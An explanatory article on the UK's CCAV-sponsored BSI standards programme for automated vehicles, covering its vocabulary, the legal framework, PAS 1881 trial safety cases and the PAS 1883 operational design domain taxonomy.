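# The UK Standards Programme for Connected and Automated Vehicles (CCAV and BSI)

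## The programme, its documents and its shared vocabulary

The UK standards programme for connected and automated vehicles is government-funded and produces free technical standards for self-driving vehicles. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, produces the documents. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), the government unit for self-driving policy, has sponsored the programme since 2019. Many vehicles are both connected and automated. A connected vehicle exchanges data wirelessly with other vehicles, roadside equipment or other networks, and an automated vehicle has hardware and software that can drive it.

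Two of the main documents are publicly available specifications (PAS), a type of standard that BSI can produce quickly. PAS 1881 covers the safety case for a trial, and PAS 1883 covers how to describe the conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself. In an early version of the programme's vocabulary, BSI (2020) told readers to use both with PAS 11281, which covers cyber security. PAS 11281 is older than the programme, and the UK's protective security authority, not CCAV, sponsored it.

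BSI, founded in 1901, was the world's first national standards body. More than 95% of its work goes into international and European standards, according to *Connected and autonomous vehicles* (Fleming, Peters and colleagues, 2017). BSI's role rests on a Royal Charter and a memorandum of understanding with the government. The memorandum also allows BSI to publish documents that are quicker to produce than a formal British Standard, and the CCAV programme consists almost entirely of these.

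### How BSI makes a PAS and a Flex

A PAS usually begins with a sponsor who wants a standard in a new area and will pay for it. BSI's *Guide to participating in the development of a PAS* explains that BSI then engages a technical author to write the draft and convenes a steering group that broadly represents the interested parties. The draft goes out for public comment, BSI and the group resolve the comments, and BSI publishes the document. A review follows, usually after two years under BSI's older rules. The comment period can be short. *Call for reviewers BSI PAS 1885 and PAS 11281*, a 2018 notice from the IET, an engineers' professional body, gave readers about four weeks for each of two automotive drafts. It also warned against regarding a PAS as a British, European or international standard.

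A BSI Flex is a standard that BSI publishes in successive versions. *Principles of BSI Flex standardization* (BSI, 2022) sets out the procedure. An advisory group, typically of 8 to 20 members, agrees a first version. BSI takes public comments after releasing it for use, rather than before, and uses them to develop the next version. Agreement doesn't require unanimity, only that no important party maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. If the group cannot agree on a passage, BSI can leave it out and try again in the next version. A gap in a Flex may therefore reflect either a dispute or a subject nobody raised, and readers cannot easily tell which.

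As sponsor, CCAV can choose which subjects get a standard much more easily than it can decide what the standard contains. Under the Flex rules, a sponsor can propose the scope, nominate the technical author and suggest members of the advisory group, on which it typically sits. It cannot veto the other members or the final text, and a BSI employee chairs the meetings.

The label "PAS" or "Flex" shows which process BSI used to develop a document, and a second label shows how strict the document is. In a specification, "shall" marks requirements that users must meet before they can claim to comply. In a code of practice, "should" marks recommendations that users can depart from for a good reason. A guide contains only advice. Either process can produce any of these types. For example, PAS 1884 is a guide and BSI Flex 1889 is a specification.

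### From a survey of gaps to a fourth contract

The idea of a national programme came out of research that BSI did between May and December 2016 with the Transport Systems Catapult, a publicly backed innovation centre, and with CCAV's support. Fleming, who led the project at BSI, and his colleagues searched two standards databases, ran an online survey and a workshop, and interviewed people across the industry. They found 661 relevant standards, of which the international body ISO had published 381. The largest subject group, with 244 standards, was connected-vehicle technology. Very few standards dealt specifically with automated vehicles.

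In the strategy of March 2017, Fleming and colleagues named 15 priority areas and ranked them by impact and feasibility. These four came top:

- communication between vehicles, and between vehicles and infrastructure
- management of traffic and road space
- cyber security of the whole vehicle system
- security of the supply chain

The strategy dealt with whether the vehicle drives safely separately from these four areas, in three others: testing, functional safety in design (protection against the hazards of malfunctioning electronics), and the assessment and approval of whole systems. It called for work on these three to begin promptly because public acceptance depended on them. It also recommended public investment in standards and "agile" ways of writing them.

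The programme that followed adopted the recommendations on funding and method, but it started from the second list of subjects. BSI announced it in July 2019, with CCAV, the Department for Transport, the funding agency Innovate UK and Zenzic, which coordinates the UK's self-driving testbeds, as partners. Symonds (2019), in *BSI launches standards program for development of autonomous vehicles in the UK*, reported that the first two documents would be PAS 1880 and PAS 1881, both on safety. Officials also had an economic motive, because government research forecast that the UK industry would be worth £52 billion by 2035.

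BSI first described the work as a two-year programme, but it is now in its fourth phase. Phases 1 and 2 took place between 2019 and early 2022. The Phase 3 contract was worth £2,051,102 and covered April 2022 to March 2025, according to Contracts Finder's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Standards Programme* (2022), a notice on the government's procurement site. The department awarded the contract to BSI without competition, and the notice dates the award to November 2022, nearly eight months after the contract's start date.

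For phase 4, the Department for Transport's *Connected and Automated Mobility Standards Programme* (2026) lists a first notice in March 2026, an award notice on 30 April and the contract details on 13 May. These came about thirteen months after the scheduled end of phase 3. The official summary gives no price, but Stotles' *Connected and Automated Mobility Standards Programme*, an entry in a commercial procurement tracker, lists £1,646,400. If the tracker is right, the two latest phases together cost about £3.7 million.

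The funding has paid for much more than PAS 1881 and PAS 1883. The table draws on the list in BSI's *Connected and Automated Mobility (CAM) Standards Programme*. Its entry for PAS 1880 follows Symonds's description at the launch, and two later documents come from BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* and *Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications*.

| Document | Kind | Subject |
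|---|---|---|
| PAS 1880 | Guidelines | Assessing the safety of control systems, from driverless pods to production vehicles |
| PAS 1882 | Specification | Collecting and managing trial data for the investigation of incidents |
| PAS 1884 | Guide | Safety operators, the trained people who supervise a vehicle on trial and can intervene |
| BSI Flex 1886 | Guide | Remote operation: the technical system |
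| BSI Flex 1887 | Guide | Remote operation: the human operator |
| BSI Flex 1888 | Guide | Choosing how and where to stop when the driving system degrades or fails |
| BSI Flex 1889 | Specification | A formalised natural language for describing driving scenarios |
| BSI Flex 1891 | Specification | A classification of the behaviours of automated vehicles and other road users |

CCAV and BSI have also issued reports, including one on safe stopping, the subject of Flex 1888.

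### Why the programme needed a dictionary

Because several groups of experts were drafting at once, they soon used the same words to mean different things. The worst case was the field's central term, "automated driving system" (ADS). PAS 1881:2020 applied it to systems that performed "all, or some" of the driving tasks, while PAS 1883:2020 applied it only to systems that performed the entire task.

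A car may have adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, and a lane-keeping function that steers continuously to hold it in its lane. The driver still has to watch the road, notice a cyclist about to pull out and decide whether to overtake. This car has an ADS under PAS 1881:2020, which requires the system to perform only some of the driving tasks, but not under PAS 1883:2020, which requires it to perform all of them. A team working from both documents would therefore have been writing a safety case for an ADS whose operating conditions it could not describe under PAS 1883:2020.

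BSI Flex 1890, the programme's vocabulary, distinguishes a "driving automation system" from an "automated driving system". Its fifth version, BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), defines the first as hardware and software that can perform "part or all" of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis, and the second as a system that can perform all of that task. A car with cruise control and lane-keeping has the first but not the second. BSI took both definitions from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE that sorts driving automation into numbered levels. Driving automation systems cover levels 1 to 5, and automated driving systems cover only levels 3 to 5.

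The distinction is sound, but the two terms are easy to confuse because they contain nearly the same words in a different order. FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024), from an EU-funded glossary that makes the same distinction, also notes the similarity. Product names add to the confusion. In the fifth version, "lane-keeping assist" nudges a car back when it is about to leave its lane, "lane centring" steers continuously, and an "automated lane keeping system" can run a car on a motorway for extended periods without further input from the driver.

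Both of BSI's definitions depend on the term "dynamic driving task", which the fifth version divides by timescale. Operational functions, such as steering within a lane or braking for a hazard, take milliseconds. Tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or judging a gap, take seconds. Strategic functions, such as choosing a destination or planning a trip, are not part of the task, so a vehicle can count as driving itself even though a person decides where it goes.

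The "operational design domain" (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving automation system is meant to function, including roads, weather, traffic and time of day. BSI applies the term to driving automation systems, the broader category, so a lane-keeping car also has an ODD. A "safety case" is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system and activity are acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

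The vocabulary also defines terms for when a vehicle cannot continue its trip. The vehicle performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre" to reach a "minimal risk condition", which the fifth version defines as a stable, stopped condition. Either a human driver or the ADS can bring the vehicle to this condition. In BSI's examples, a vehicle on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might pull on to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might stop immediately.

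A "minimal risk" stop can still be dangerous. One that suits a shuttle could be lethal in a motorway lane. Highways News' *CCAV and BSI issue new guidance on safe stopping of automated vehicles*, which reports on the CCAV and BSI paper on the subject, says that the least risky manoeuvre depends heavily on the circumstances and that the difficulty is greatest with no safety driver on board. For that paper, BSI asked people in the industry what they needed. BSI's *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice* says that existing standards did not cover the variety of real situations, and that the choice of response should take account of the event that triggered it. Flex 1888 therefore combines the trigger, manoeuvre and final condition into one concept, the "minimal risk event". According to BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles*, the second version adds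 stop requests from people and alternative responses to degraded functionality.

In the fifth version, the definitions for remote operation affect who counts as driving. A "remote driver" is someone out of sight of the vehicle who does any one of several things, such as steering, braking, or watching the road in readiness for an immediate, safety-critical intervention. A person in a control room can therefore be driving without ever touching the controls. Sending the vehicle a revised goal is "remote assistance", which does not count as driving.

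### Six versions, and who uses them

BSI issued the vocabulary in January 2020 and revised it in May and October 2020, March 2022, April 2023 and March 2025. Its rules provide for a new version, or some other decision, within about six months. The first two gaps between versions were that short, but the next three lasted 17, 13 and 23 months. The vocabulary is now much more like an ordinary standard with occasional revisions.

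The text has also grown. The fourth version had 95 terms, according to the AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue of standards. The fifth had 103, according to *Don't get caught at the wheel, get your automated driving terminology right*, an article from IMI, a motor trade institute. The sixth defines 131 terms and 59 abbreviations, and BSI says it reflects the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and comments from industry. With the fifth version, BSI also changed "vehicles" in the title to "mobility", so newer documents use CAM where older ones use CAV. Fleming told IMI that the change recognised a wider transport system around the vehicles.

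BSI's *Safety driver* (2023) shows how small edits to a definition can change a job. In the first version, a safety driver was a "human operative" at the controls, ready to intervene in the driving. From the second version in 2020, the same person also had to keep the trial within its limits by enforcing the operational design domain and acting in accordance with the safety case.

The vocabulary is meant to prevent misunderstandings, but its fifth version gives "lane departure prevention" two conflicting meanings. It lists the term as another name for "emergency lane keeping", a system that tries to stop a car from crossing a lane marking into danger. On the next page, "lane departure prevention" has its own entry, which describes a system that only warns the driver and applies no control inputs. This second definition is identical to the one for "lane departure warning", so it looks like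 a copying error.

BSI wrote the vocabulary for insurers, regulators, legislators, manufacturers, operators and consumers, but evidence that these groups use it is limited. The clearest users are people who write other definitions. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in the same EU-funded glossary, first appeared about two weeks after BSI's fifth version took effect. Its explanation repeats BSI's definition and examples almost verbatim without naming BSI. Both may draw on an earlier source, but the shared examples of the hard shoulder and the damaged lidar make copying more likely.

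The trade press has had more trouble with the vocabulary. IMI urged its readers to learn the terms, then advised them to correct anyone who says "self-driving" instead of "automated driving". The fifth version of the vocabulary treats the two as synonyms, and BSI kept "self-driving" because the public understands it.

### Where the standards stand in law

A BSI Flex is voluntary unless a regulation directly requires it, though BSI acknowledges that a contract can make it a commercial necessity. Following a Flex does not exempt anyone from legal obligations. The same is broadly true of a PAS.

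The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, created a separate route for deployment on public roads. According to the *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle first goes through type approval, the established technical assessment of vehicle designs, which here covers safety and cyber security. Its makers can then apply for authorisation, in which the government assesses whether the system is self-driving. An authorisation identifies the features that qualify and specifies whether each one works with a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over, or without one.

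The Law Commission, whose joint report with its Scottish counterpart led to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), sat on the advisory group for the fifth version of BSI's vocabulary, and BSI adapted several of the Commissions' terms before Parliament legislated. Some definitions in the vocabulary and the Act still differ. BSI's 2023 definition of an "authorised self-driving entity" was the organisation that puts a vehicle forward and answers for its safe and lawful behaviour, while the Act defines it as whoever has been designated under the authorisation requirements. The Act also has its own counterpart to the operational design domain, the "authorised locations and circumstances" of a feature. Because an engineer decides the operational design domain and the authorisation sets the permitted locations and circumstances, a car could be technically able to drive itself in places where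 it is not authorised to do so.

The definitions differ most for "self-driving". In the fifth version, automated driving happens whenever an ADS performs the dynamic driving task. The government's guidance for the emergency services, *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*, explains that under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 a vehicle is "driving itself" only if no individual is controlling it and none needs to monitor it. If a prototype's software does all the driving while a safety driver watches because the software is unproven, the vehicle is self-driving under BSI's definition but not under the 2018 Act's. The 2018 definition still has practical effect because operators of automated services that resemble taxis or buses are expected to have their vehicles listed under that Act, as well as to obtain a permit under the 2024 Act.

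The full authorisation route also needs a statement of safety principles, which will guide the Transport Secretary's decisions on which vehicles to allow and the monitoring of those already on the road. CCAV opened a consultation on a draft on 17 June 2026, with a closing date of 9 September. The draft builds on the Act's standard that vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to a summary by BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, the principles cover vehicle control, anticipation and perception of hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adaptability to road conditions. Subject to the consultation's outcome, the government plans to lay the final statement before Parliament for approval in 2027.

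## PAS 1881: the safety case for trials

Before a company can apply for authorisation, it has to test unfinished vehicles on public roads. The UK does not require a permit for this. According to the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), the law requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator who is ready, able and willing to take back control. The organisation running the trial is responsible for the rest. PAS 1881 sets requirements for the safety case, in which the organisation argues that the trial is safe enough to run.

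BSI published PAS 1881 in February 2020 and replaced it in April 2022 and again in March 2026. Fowler, a technical author at the transport research company TRL, wrote the first edition, *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (2020). Her steering group included two developers of self-driving software, FiveAI and Oxbotica, as well as Highways England and Transport for London.

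### What the 2020 edition requires

The trialling organisation owns the safety case. A competent and experienced person must write it or supervise the writing, using accurate information about what the driving system can and cannot do. The case must be proportionate to the risk, so a team on a closed track can leave out parts that a team on a city street needs. The organisation must also keep the case up to date, because it has to show that the testing is safe at any given time.

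Much of the safety case describes the vehicle: how the organisation modified it, where the sensors are, which software version it runs and which controls the software operates. The organisation must also disclose the system's limits. Fowler's examples are a vehicle that cannot reverse, and one that detects obstacles ahead but not those entering from the side. These limits help define the operational design domain (ODD). The organisation must outline the ODD, explain how the system checks that it is still within the ODD, and provide evidence that the system can operate safely there.

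If the vehicle uses machine learning, the organisation must demonstrate that the system's decisions are reliable and safe and that the training data represent the ODD. A pedestrian detector trained only on daytime images, for example, would not meet this requirement for a trial after dark. The organisation must also explain how it assured the model, how it can trace decisions and why it trusts the training data. PAS 1881 does not specify a level of reliability or a test of whether data are representative, so two teams could comply with evidence of very different quality. Tracing decisions is difficult with large neural networks because engineers often cannot explain why a network produced a particular output.

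The operational risk assessment covers everyone the trial could harm, including passengers, road workers and other road users, and must state the team's assumptions about other people's behaviour. The organisation must then reduce every risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adopting each available safety measure unless the money, time and effort required would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In one of Fowler's case studies, a team planning a trial on England's main road network listed the events it most wanted to avoid and worked back to their causes. The team rated each event on a five-by-five risk matrix and analysed the high-risk ones further. It concluded that the remaining risks were ALARP and that the trial was at least as safe as existing traffic on those roads.

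The team's safety measures then become written instructions for the people running the trial. The organisation also has to prepare an emergency plan with the emergency services. Fowler suggests the plan should cover where firefighters can isolate the battery, how they can stop the vehicle moving and where they can safely get people out.

Before choosing a route, the organisation must consult the landowner or the relevant authority. For a public route, it must also carry out a safety assessment, which might cover collision records, traffic, and nearby schools or hospitals. It must show how it manages complacency, distraction and fatigue in the safety driver and monitors the driver's performance, and that the driver has enough time to recognise a problem and respond safely.

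### How far a car drifts before the driver corrects it

The safety driver's response time and the choice of route are closely connected. Fowler recommends a road wide enough for the driver's corrections, and evidence that the driver can make them without leaving the route or raising the risk of a collision. Both recommendations appear in notes, which are only advice, but evidence that the driver has enough time to respond is required.

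The figures in this example are assumed and do not come from PAS 1881 or a trial. A car 1.9 m wide is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) in the middle of a lane 3.65 m wide, with 0.875 m of space on each side. A steering fault makes it accelerate sideways at 1 m/s². After a reaction time of *t* seconds, the safety driver steers back hard enough to produce 3 m/s² in the opposite direction.

While the driver is reacting, the car drifts ½*t*² metres and reaches a sideways speed of *t* metres per second. The correction takes *t*/3 seconds to stop the drift, during which the car moves another *t*²/6 metres sideways. The total drift is therefore ⅔*t*² metres.

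| Reaction time | Distance travelled until the drift stops | Sideways drift | Width needed for the car and a drift to either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 17.9 m | 0.67 m | 3.2 m |
| 1.5 s | 26.8 m | 1.50 m | 4.9 m |
| 2.0 s | 35.7 m | 2.67 m | 7.2 m |

A driver who reacts in one second keeps the car in its lane with about 20 cm to spare. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds, the car ends up more than 60 cm outside the lane, where there may be a cyclist or an oncoming vehicle. Few urban roads are wide enough to make up for a slow reaction. Reducing speed is more practical, because the same steering error at half the speed produces only a quarter of the sideways acceleration.

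In another of Fowler's case studies, a team measured the drift instead of assuming it. The team deliberately caused faults in a controlled environment, a method called fault injection, and recorded how the safety drivers responded. If a road left less room beside the vehicle than the largest deviation in these tests, the driver would have to take over before passing any hazard right next to the lane. In the illustration, which uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver would have to steer manually past every cyclist. The measurements may still be optimistic, because a driver who expects a fault on a test track is likely to react faster than one who has driven for hours without incident.

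### Tests, changes and incidents

For a public trial, the 2020 edition also requires an account of earlier testing, including the tests' purpose and pass criteria. If the organisation used simulation, it must describe the simulator's limitations and compare both the simulated and the real trial environment with the ODD. This comparison can reveal, for example, that a simulated street had no parked vans although the real route has many.

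The security assessment covers cyber, physical and personnel security, and extends to the company's internal systems. Fowler notes that a safety operator with an emergency override can manage some cyber risks in a prototype. This depends on the override still working during an attack.

Each change that could affect safety must be classified, assessed and, where appropriate, tested. The organisation must record the changes and validate the system's performance before public testing continues. In a case study of automated pods, the team repeated the tests the vehicle had passed as well as those it had failed, in case a software fix had made something else worse.

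The organisation has to assess the ethical impact of a public trial before running it. It also needs approval from an ethics committee for any testing that could affect a participant or a member of the public, even indirectly. This would include almost any test on a public road. However, the organisation arranges the committee itself, and Fowler says only that independent members might be necessary.

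The safety case must explain how staff identify, classify and report incidents and near misses, and how the organisation records each time the automated system disengages. It must also include abort criteria, which the organisation sets itself, specifying the kinds of incident that would stop the trial until a safety review is complete. To support investigations, the Department for Transport's 2023 code recommends recording at least the 30 seconds before an incident and the 15 seconds after it.

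### What the safety case takes from the engineers

All of this is operational safety, which concerns the vehicle's use on a particular route among particular people. System safety concerns whether the vehicle and its software are themselves safe, and the 2020 edition leaves it to other standards. System safety includes functional safety, cyber security and the "safety of the intended functionality", which deals with systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate. For example, a camera system may have no fault but still fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair.

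The operational case needs only an overview of the system safety assessments. The overview must state who carried them out, how competent and how independent of the trial's participants the assessors were, which standards they followed and what safety goals they set. The assessors don't have to be independent. A safety case can therefore comply while relying on engineering results that its author can't check. If the engineers missed a fault that releases the brakes when a computer restarts, even a careful route assessment would be unlikely to reveal it.

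Fowler argues that the system analysis and the operational analysis should inform each other. In the project that used fault injection, the engineers found limitations that became instructions for the safety driver. The operational analysis produced engineering requirements, such as a robust emergency cut-out switch and sensor mountings that would not block an airbag. This is a good way to find problems that both teams might otherwise miss, but it appears in an annex of examples. The requirement is only that the risk assessment take account of results from the system analysis.

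The 2020 edition of PAS 1881 requires assurance that a person can always override the system and return the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The override is the main protection if the system analysis is wrong, because it lets a person stop the vehicle even when nobody predicted the fault. The 2020 edition gives little guidance on how to prove that the override will always work, beyond suggesting an analysis of possible design failures.

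### From remote operators to a person on board

BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicles* (2022) describes the second edition as a full revision based on recent trials. The new edition added requirements for a safety management system, the permanent arrangements through which an organisation assigns responsibility for safety and checks its own work, whereas the safety case covers a particular trial. It still applied to all levels of driving automation.

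The third edition has a narrower scope. According to BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), it applies only where a safety driver or operator inside the vehicle continuously monitors the vehicle and its surroundings and can intervene immediately. Within that scope it is more detailed, and the document has grown from 32 pages in 2020 to 58. BSI lists new requirements for:

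- robust and well-designed override controls, for planned takeovers as well as emergencies
- route assessments that inform the risk assessment
- the assurance and documentation of modifications to the base vehicle
- the review and approval of safety cases
- safety management systems and insurance

It also includes a method for prioritising incidents and near misses. The additions on overrides and approval address two of the weakest parts of the 2020 text.

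The 2026 edition also changes the test of acceptable risk. The organisation must now show both that risks are ALARP and that the trial presents no unreasonable risk, which matches the definition of safety in the Department for Transport's 2023 code. A trial can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a team fails the ALARP test if it leaves out a cheap warning light that would reduce an already small risk. Even when a team has taken every practicable measure, the remaining risk may be unreasonable to impose on other road users.

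The 2020 edition allowed a remote operator to supervise the vehicle instead of a person on board. The organisation had to show that safety, situational awareness, control and response times would be at least as good as with an alert, competent driver at the wheel. Fowler offered two ways to achieve this. Either the vehicle could reliably drive within its ODD and reach a minimal risk condition without help, or the remote operator could take over as well as someone in the driver's seat. The second way is especially difficult because any delay in the video link adds to the operator's reaction time. In the drift illustration, a half-second delay would increase the sideways movement from 0.67 m to 1.50 m.

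An organisation whose only safety operator is outside the vehicle can no longer use the current edition of PAS 1881, and BSI's separate documents on remote operation are only guides. Vehicles without a safety driver now have their own official route, described in *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), which the government published two weeks after the new PAS. The division is sensible because an override inside an empty vehicle is no help. But the 2023 code allowed remotely supervised trials, and if the June 2026 revision kept that option, these trials are lawful even though the current PAS 1881 does not cover them.

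### The trialling code and the test beds

The code is the standard's main link with government policy. In the 2023 version, the Department for Transport expects organisations to develop a detailed safety case before a trial and names PAS 1881:2022 as one of the standards to consider. The recommendation is fairly weak, and the code is itself guidance, but failure to follow the code may be relevant to liability in court, which gives organisations a reason to take the standard seriously.

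The Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the code's main web page, records an update on 24 June 2026. The department simplified the requirements for safety drivers, made the terminology more consistent and changed the contact details. The summary of the update doesn't mention a change to the recommended standards, although BSI had replaced the 2022 edition of PAS 1881 three months earlier.

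The UK's test beds have their own guidance, the Safety Case Framework, which Zenzic produced with TRL. Zenzic announced version 2.0 in *BSI automated vehicle standards programme publishes first safety requirements for road trials* on the day BSI released PAS 1881. The framework is meant to give test beds a consistent approach, based on the PAS, so that developers can move between sites more easily. It has separate editions for people who write safety cases and people who review them.

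### Three trials and their assessors

Two early trials in London published abridged safety cases a few months before the first edition of PAS 1881. TRL wrote both while it was also working on PAS 1881, so they are better evidence of the standard's origins than of its adoption by others.

TRL's *StreetWise* (2019) covers FiveAI's trial between Croydon and Bromley. Modified Ford Mondeos drove a route of about 7 miles with a maximum speed limit of 30 mph. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and a test engineer in the passenger seat monitored the system. TRL assessed the route and the test results, and the insurer Direct Line helped approve changes before they were used on public roads. One of Fowler's case studies in the PAS appears to describe the same project.

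The trial in TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019) was much slower and shorter. A Nissan minibus modified by StreetDrone drove less than a mile on private roads open to the public at the Royal Arsenal in Greenwich, where the speed limit was 5 mph. It still had more staff on board (a safety driver, a software engineer and a steward), as well as marshals along the route. The team planned to carry no passengers in the first phase. It identified ten main risks, including collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, driver fatigue and a cyber security breach.

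The clearest use of the published standard was in Project Endeavour, a partly government-funded project that ran services in London, Oxford and Birmingham. BSI assessed Oxbotica's safety case, and Computer Weekly's *Project Endeavour concludes with autonomous vehicle passenger rides in London* reported that Oxbotica was the first company to go through this assessment. BSI's *Driving standards for autonomous vehicles with Project Endeavour* (2021) describes the first stage, a three-day remote audit in February 2021 meant to establish whether Oxbotica was ready for the second. The audit covered all the main clauses of PAS 1881:2020 and parts of the government's code.

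Oxbotica says the whole assessment took six months and included document reviews, visits to its facilities and a visit to the live trial in Birmingham. The assessment also covered PAS 1883:2020. Oxbotica announced that it had demonstrated conformity, but neither company's account lists any failures the auditors found or any changes that followed. BSI hoped to turn the method into a standard assessment scheme for other companies.

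These assessments were less independent than they might appear. BSI published the standard, belonged to the Endeavour consortium and carried out the audit. TRL supplied the standard's author, helped BSI develop the criteria for the first stage and then acted as independent observer while also a partner in the project. In the FiveAI trial, TRL wrote the safety case and called itself an independent safety assessor. TRL's *Safety Cases for Automated Vehicle Technology Trials* adds that the company advised on the government's code and Transport for London's guidance. The overlap arose partly because few organisations had comparable experience when these trials began, but the same people's blind spots could have affected the standard, the safety cases and the reviews.

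There is less recent evidence that companies use PAS 1881. Oxbotica, now Oxa, states in *Safety is our business* that its road tests follow PAS 1881, but this is the company's own description and doesn't specify an edition. Trials with a person on board still matter commercially. *Tech firm Wayve has got the first licence from TfL* (2026) reports that paying passengers in London can ride in Wayve's self-driving cars under the trialling code, with a licensed private hire driver supervising.

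### Who accepts the safety case

Fowler states that compliance with PAS 1881:2020 does not guarantee that the relevant organisations will accept a safety case, so a road authority could still object to a trial that meets every requirement. However, TRL's *Assuring the safety of connected and automated vehicle trials*, guidance written for local councils during Project Endeavour, explains that councils have no responsibility to approve trials on their roads and that many lack the expertise to interpret a safety case.

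TRL advises councils against accepting the safety case of an independently run trial, because this could make them partly liable for an accident. It recommends that they contribute local knowledge and rely on either a third-party review or a declaration by the trialling organisation. A declaration is cheap, but the organisation is vouching for itself. An independent review is more convincing, although TRL sells such services and so has a commercial interest in recommending one. Insurers have more power than councils, since a trial without insurance is illegal.

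Residents have less information than any of these organisations. The 2020 edition requires a public version of the safety case for trials in public places, while the 2023 code only recommends one. The public version can be a high-level summary without sensitive information, as long as readers can follow the overall method for ensuring safety. There are good reasons to withhold some details, especially about security, but a summary can leave out a lot. FiveAI's nine-page public document, which predates this rule, describes the safety driver as the "primary mitigation" for the risks of automated operation, but it gives no figures for how quickly the drivers reacted in tests or how often they had to take over.

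## PAS 1883: describing where and when an automated vehicle can drive

A safety case depends on a clear description of the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), and PAS 1883 supplies the terms for it. BSI published the first edition as a specification in August 2020. In March 2025 it replaced that edition with a guide to ISO 34503, an international standard that drew on the first edition.

Khastgir wrote the first edition, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), at WMG, an engineering department of the University of Warwick. The steering group included the Met Office, the National Physical Laboratory and the developers Five AI and Wayve. The document applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, at which the system does all the driving but only within limits.

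### Scenery, environment and moving things

The 2020 edition sorts every condition into one of three branches.

| Branch | Main attributes | Examples of finer detail |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, fixed and temporary road structures | Road types from motorways to shared space, five kinds of roundabout, icy or flooded surfaces |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particulates, illumination, connectivity | Wind, rain and snow, fog and volcanic ash, position of the sun, satellite positioning |
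| Dynamic elements | Traffic, the automated vehicle itself | Density and flow of traffic, types of road user (including animals), the vehicle's own speed |

Parked cars belong with the dynamic elements because they can move, even if they aren't moving now.

For rain and wind, Khastgir fixes the units but leaves the categories to the user. Rain intensity must be in millimetres per hour, and the suggested bands are light (below 2.5), moderate (2.5 to 7.6), heavy (7.6 to 50), violent (50 to 100) and cloudburst (above 100). The user must also state the period and area to which the figure applies, because these can change the category. Suppose a shower drops 1 mm of rain in one minute and then stops. Its intensity is 60 mm/h (violent) averaged over that minute, but 1 mm/h (light) averaged over the hour.

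PAS 1883 requires two wind speeds in metres per second: an average, preferably over 2 to 10 minutes, and a gust, which is the peak three-second average. It defines daytime as more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night as less than 1 lux, with "low-ambient" light in between. The 2020 edition grades snowfall by visibility, from more than 1 km in light snow to less than 500 m in heavy snow, because snowfall rates are hard to define and measure.

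### The cost of a vague description

A manufacturer might use an ODD description to state what its system can do, and a city council might use one to state what it wants to buy. The writer chooses how much detail to give and can add attributes that the taxonomy lacks.

However, an author who names only a broad attribute must comply with every sub-attribute beneath it. Listing "roundabouts" without qualification, for example, means claiming that the vehicle can handle mini, double and large ones, with and without traffic lights, so developers have good reason to be specific.

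While driving, the system must monitor itself and the conditions around it. If conditions are about to fall outside the ODD, the system can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, switch to a degraded mode or, at level 3, ask the driver to take over. During a trial, the safety operator can do the monitoring. Developers must also demonstrate test procedures for the attributes they have defined, but the 2020 edition doesn't provide any such procedures.

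### Why a checklist is not enough

An annex to the 2020 edition illustrates two formats. One is a checklist in which the author marks each attribute "yes" or "no", sometimes with a limit. The checklist is easy to fill in, but because the author approves each attribute separately, it allows every combination of the approved values.

A checklist of road types and weather conditions cannot exclude just one combination of the two. Suppose a developer's vehicle can drive on motorways and A-roads in dry weather, but only on A-roads in rain. Ticking all four boxes (motorways, A-roads, dry and rainy) would also allow motorways in rain, while removing any tick would rule out two combinations instead of one. Structured text can express the exception with one more sentence, as in Khastgir's example: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]."

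Text still needs careful wording. In the same example, the sentence on bends allows a radius of curvature below 1/500 m, which is 2 mm. The intended limit was presumably a curvature of 1/500 per metre, which would allow bends with a radius of at least 500 m. An engineer would probably notice the error, but a program that applied the sentence literally would reject every real bend.

### The Capri pods in the Olympic Park

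Khastgir also applies both formats to an off-road trial that the Capri project held at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The pods could drive only in space shared with pedestrians and cyclists. The text version allows wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, and light or moderate snowfall.

Rain of 8 mm/h is heavy under the suggested bands, but the pods could still run because the description sets its limit in millimetres, not by band. The example doesn't establish whether they could run in an average wind of 12 m/s with gusts of 17 m/s, because it doesn't specify whether the 15 m/s limit applies to the average or the gusts. It also omits the period and area for the rain limit. The main text of the 2020 edition requires all of these details, so the example doesn't comply with it, although the annex it appears in is only informative.

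The two versions of the Capri description also differ on snow and standing water on the ground. The checklist allows both in "small depths only", while the text allows both without giving a limit. Under the rule about broad attributes, the text therefore means that the pods can run in snow of any depth. Neither version mentions fog, and the 2020 edition has no rule for attributes that an author leaves out, so readers have to decide how to interpret the omission.

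### ISO 34503 and its grammar

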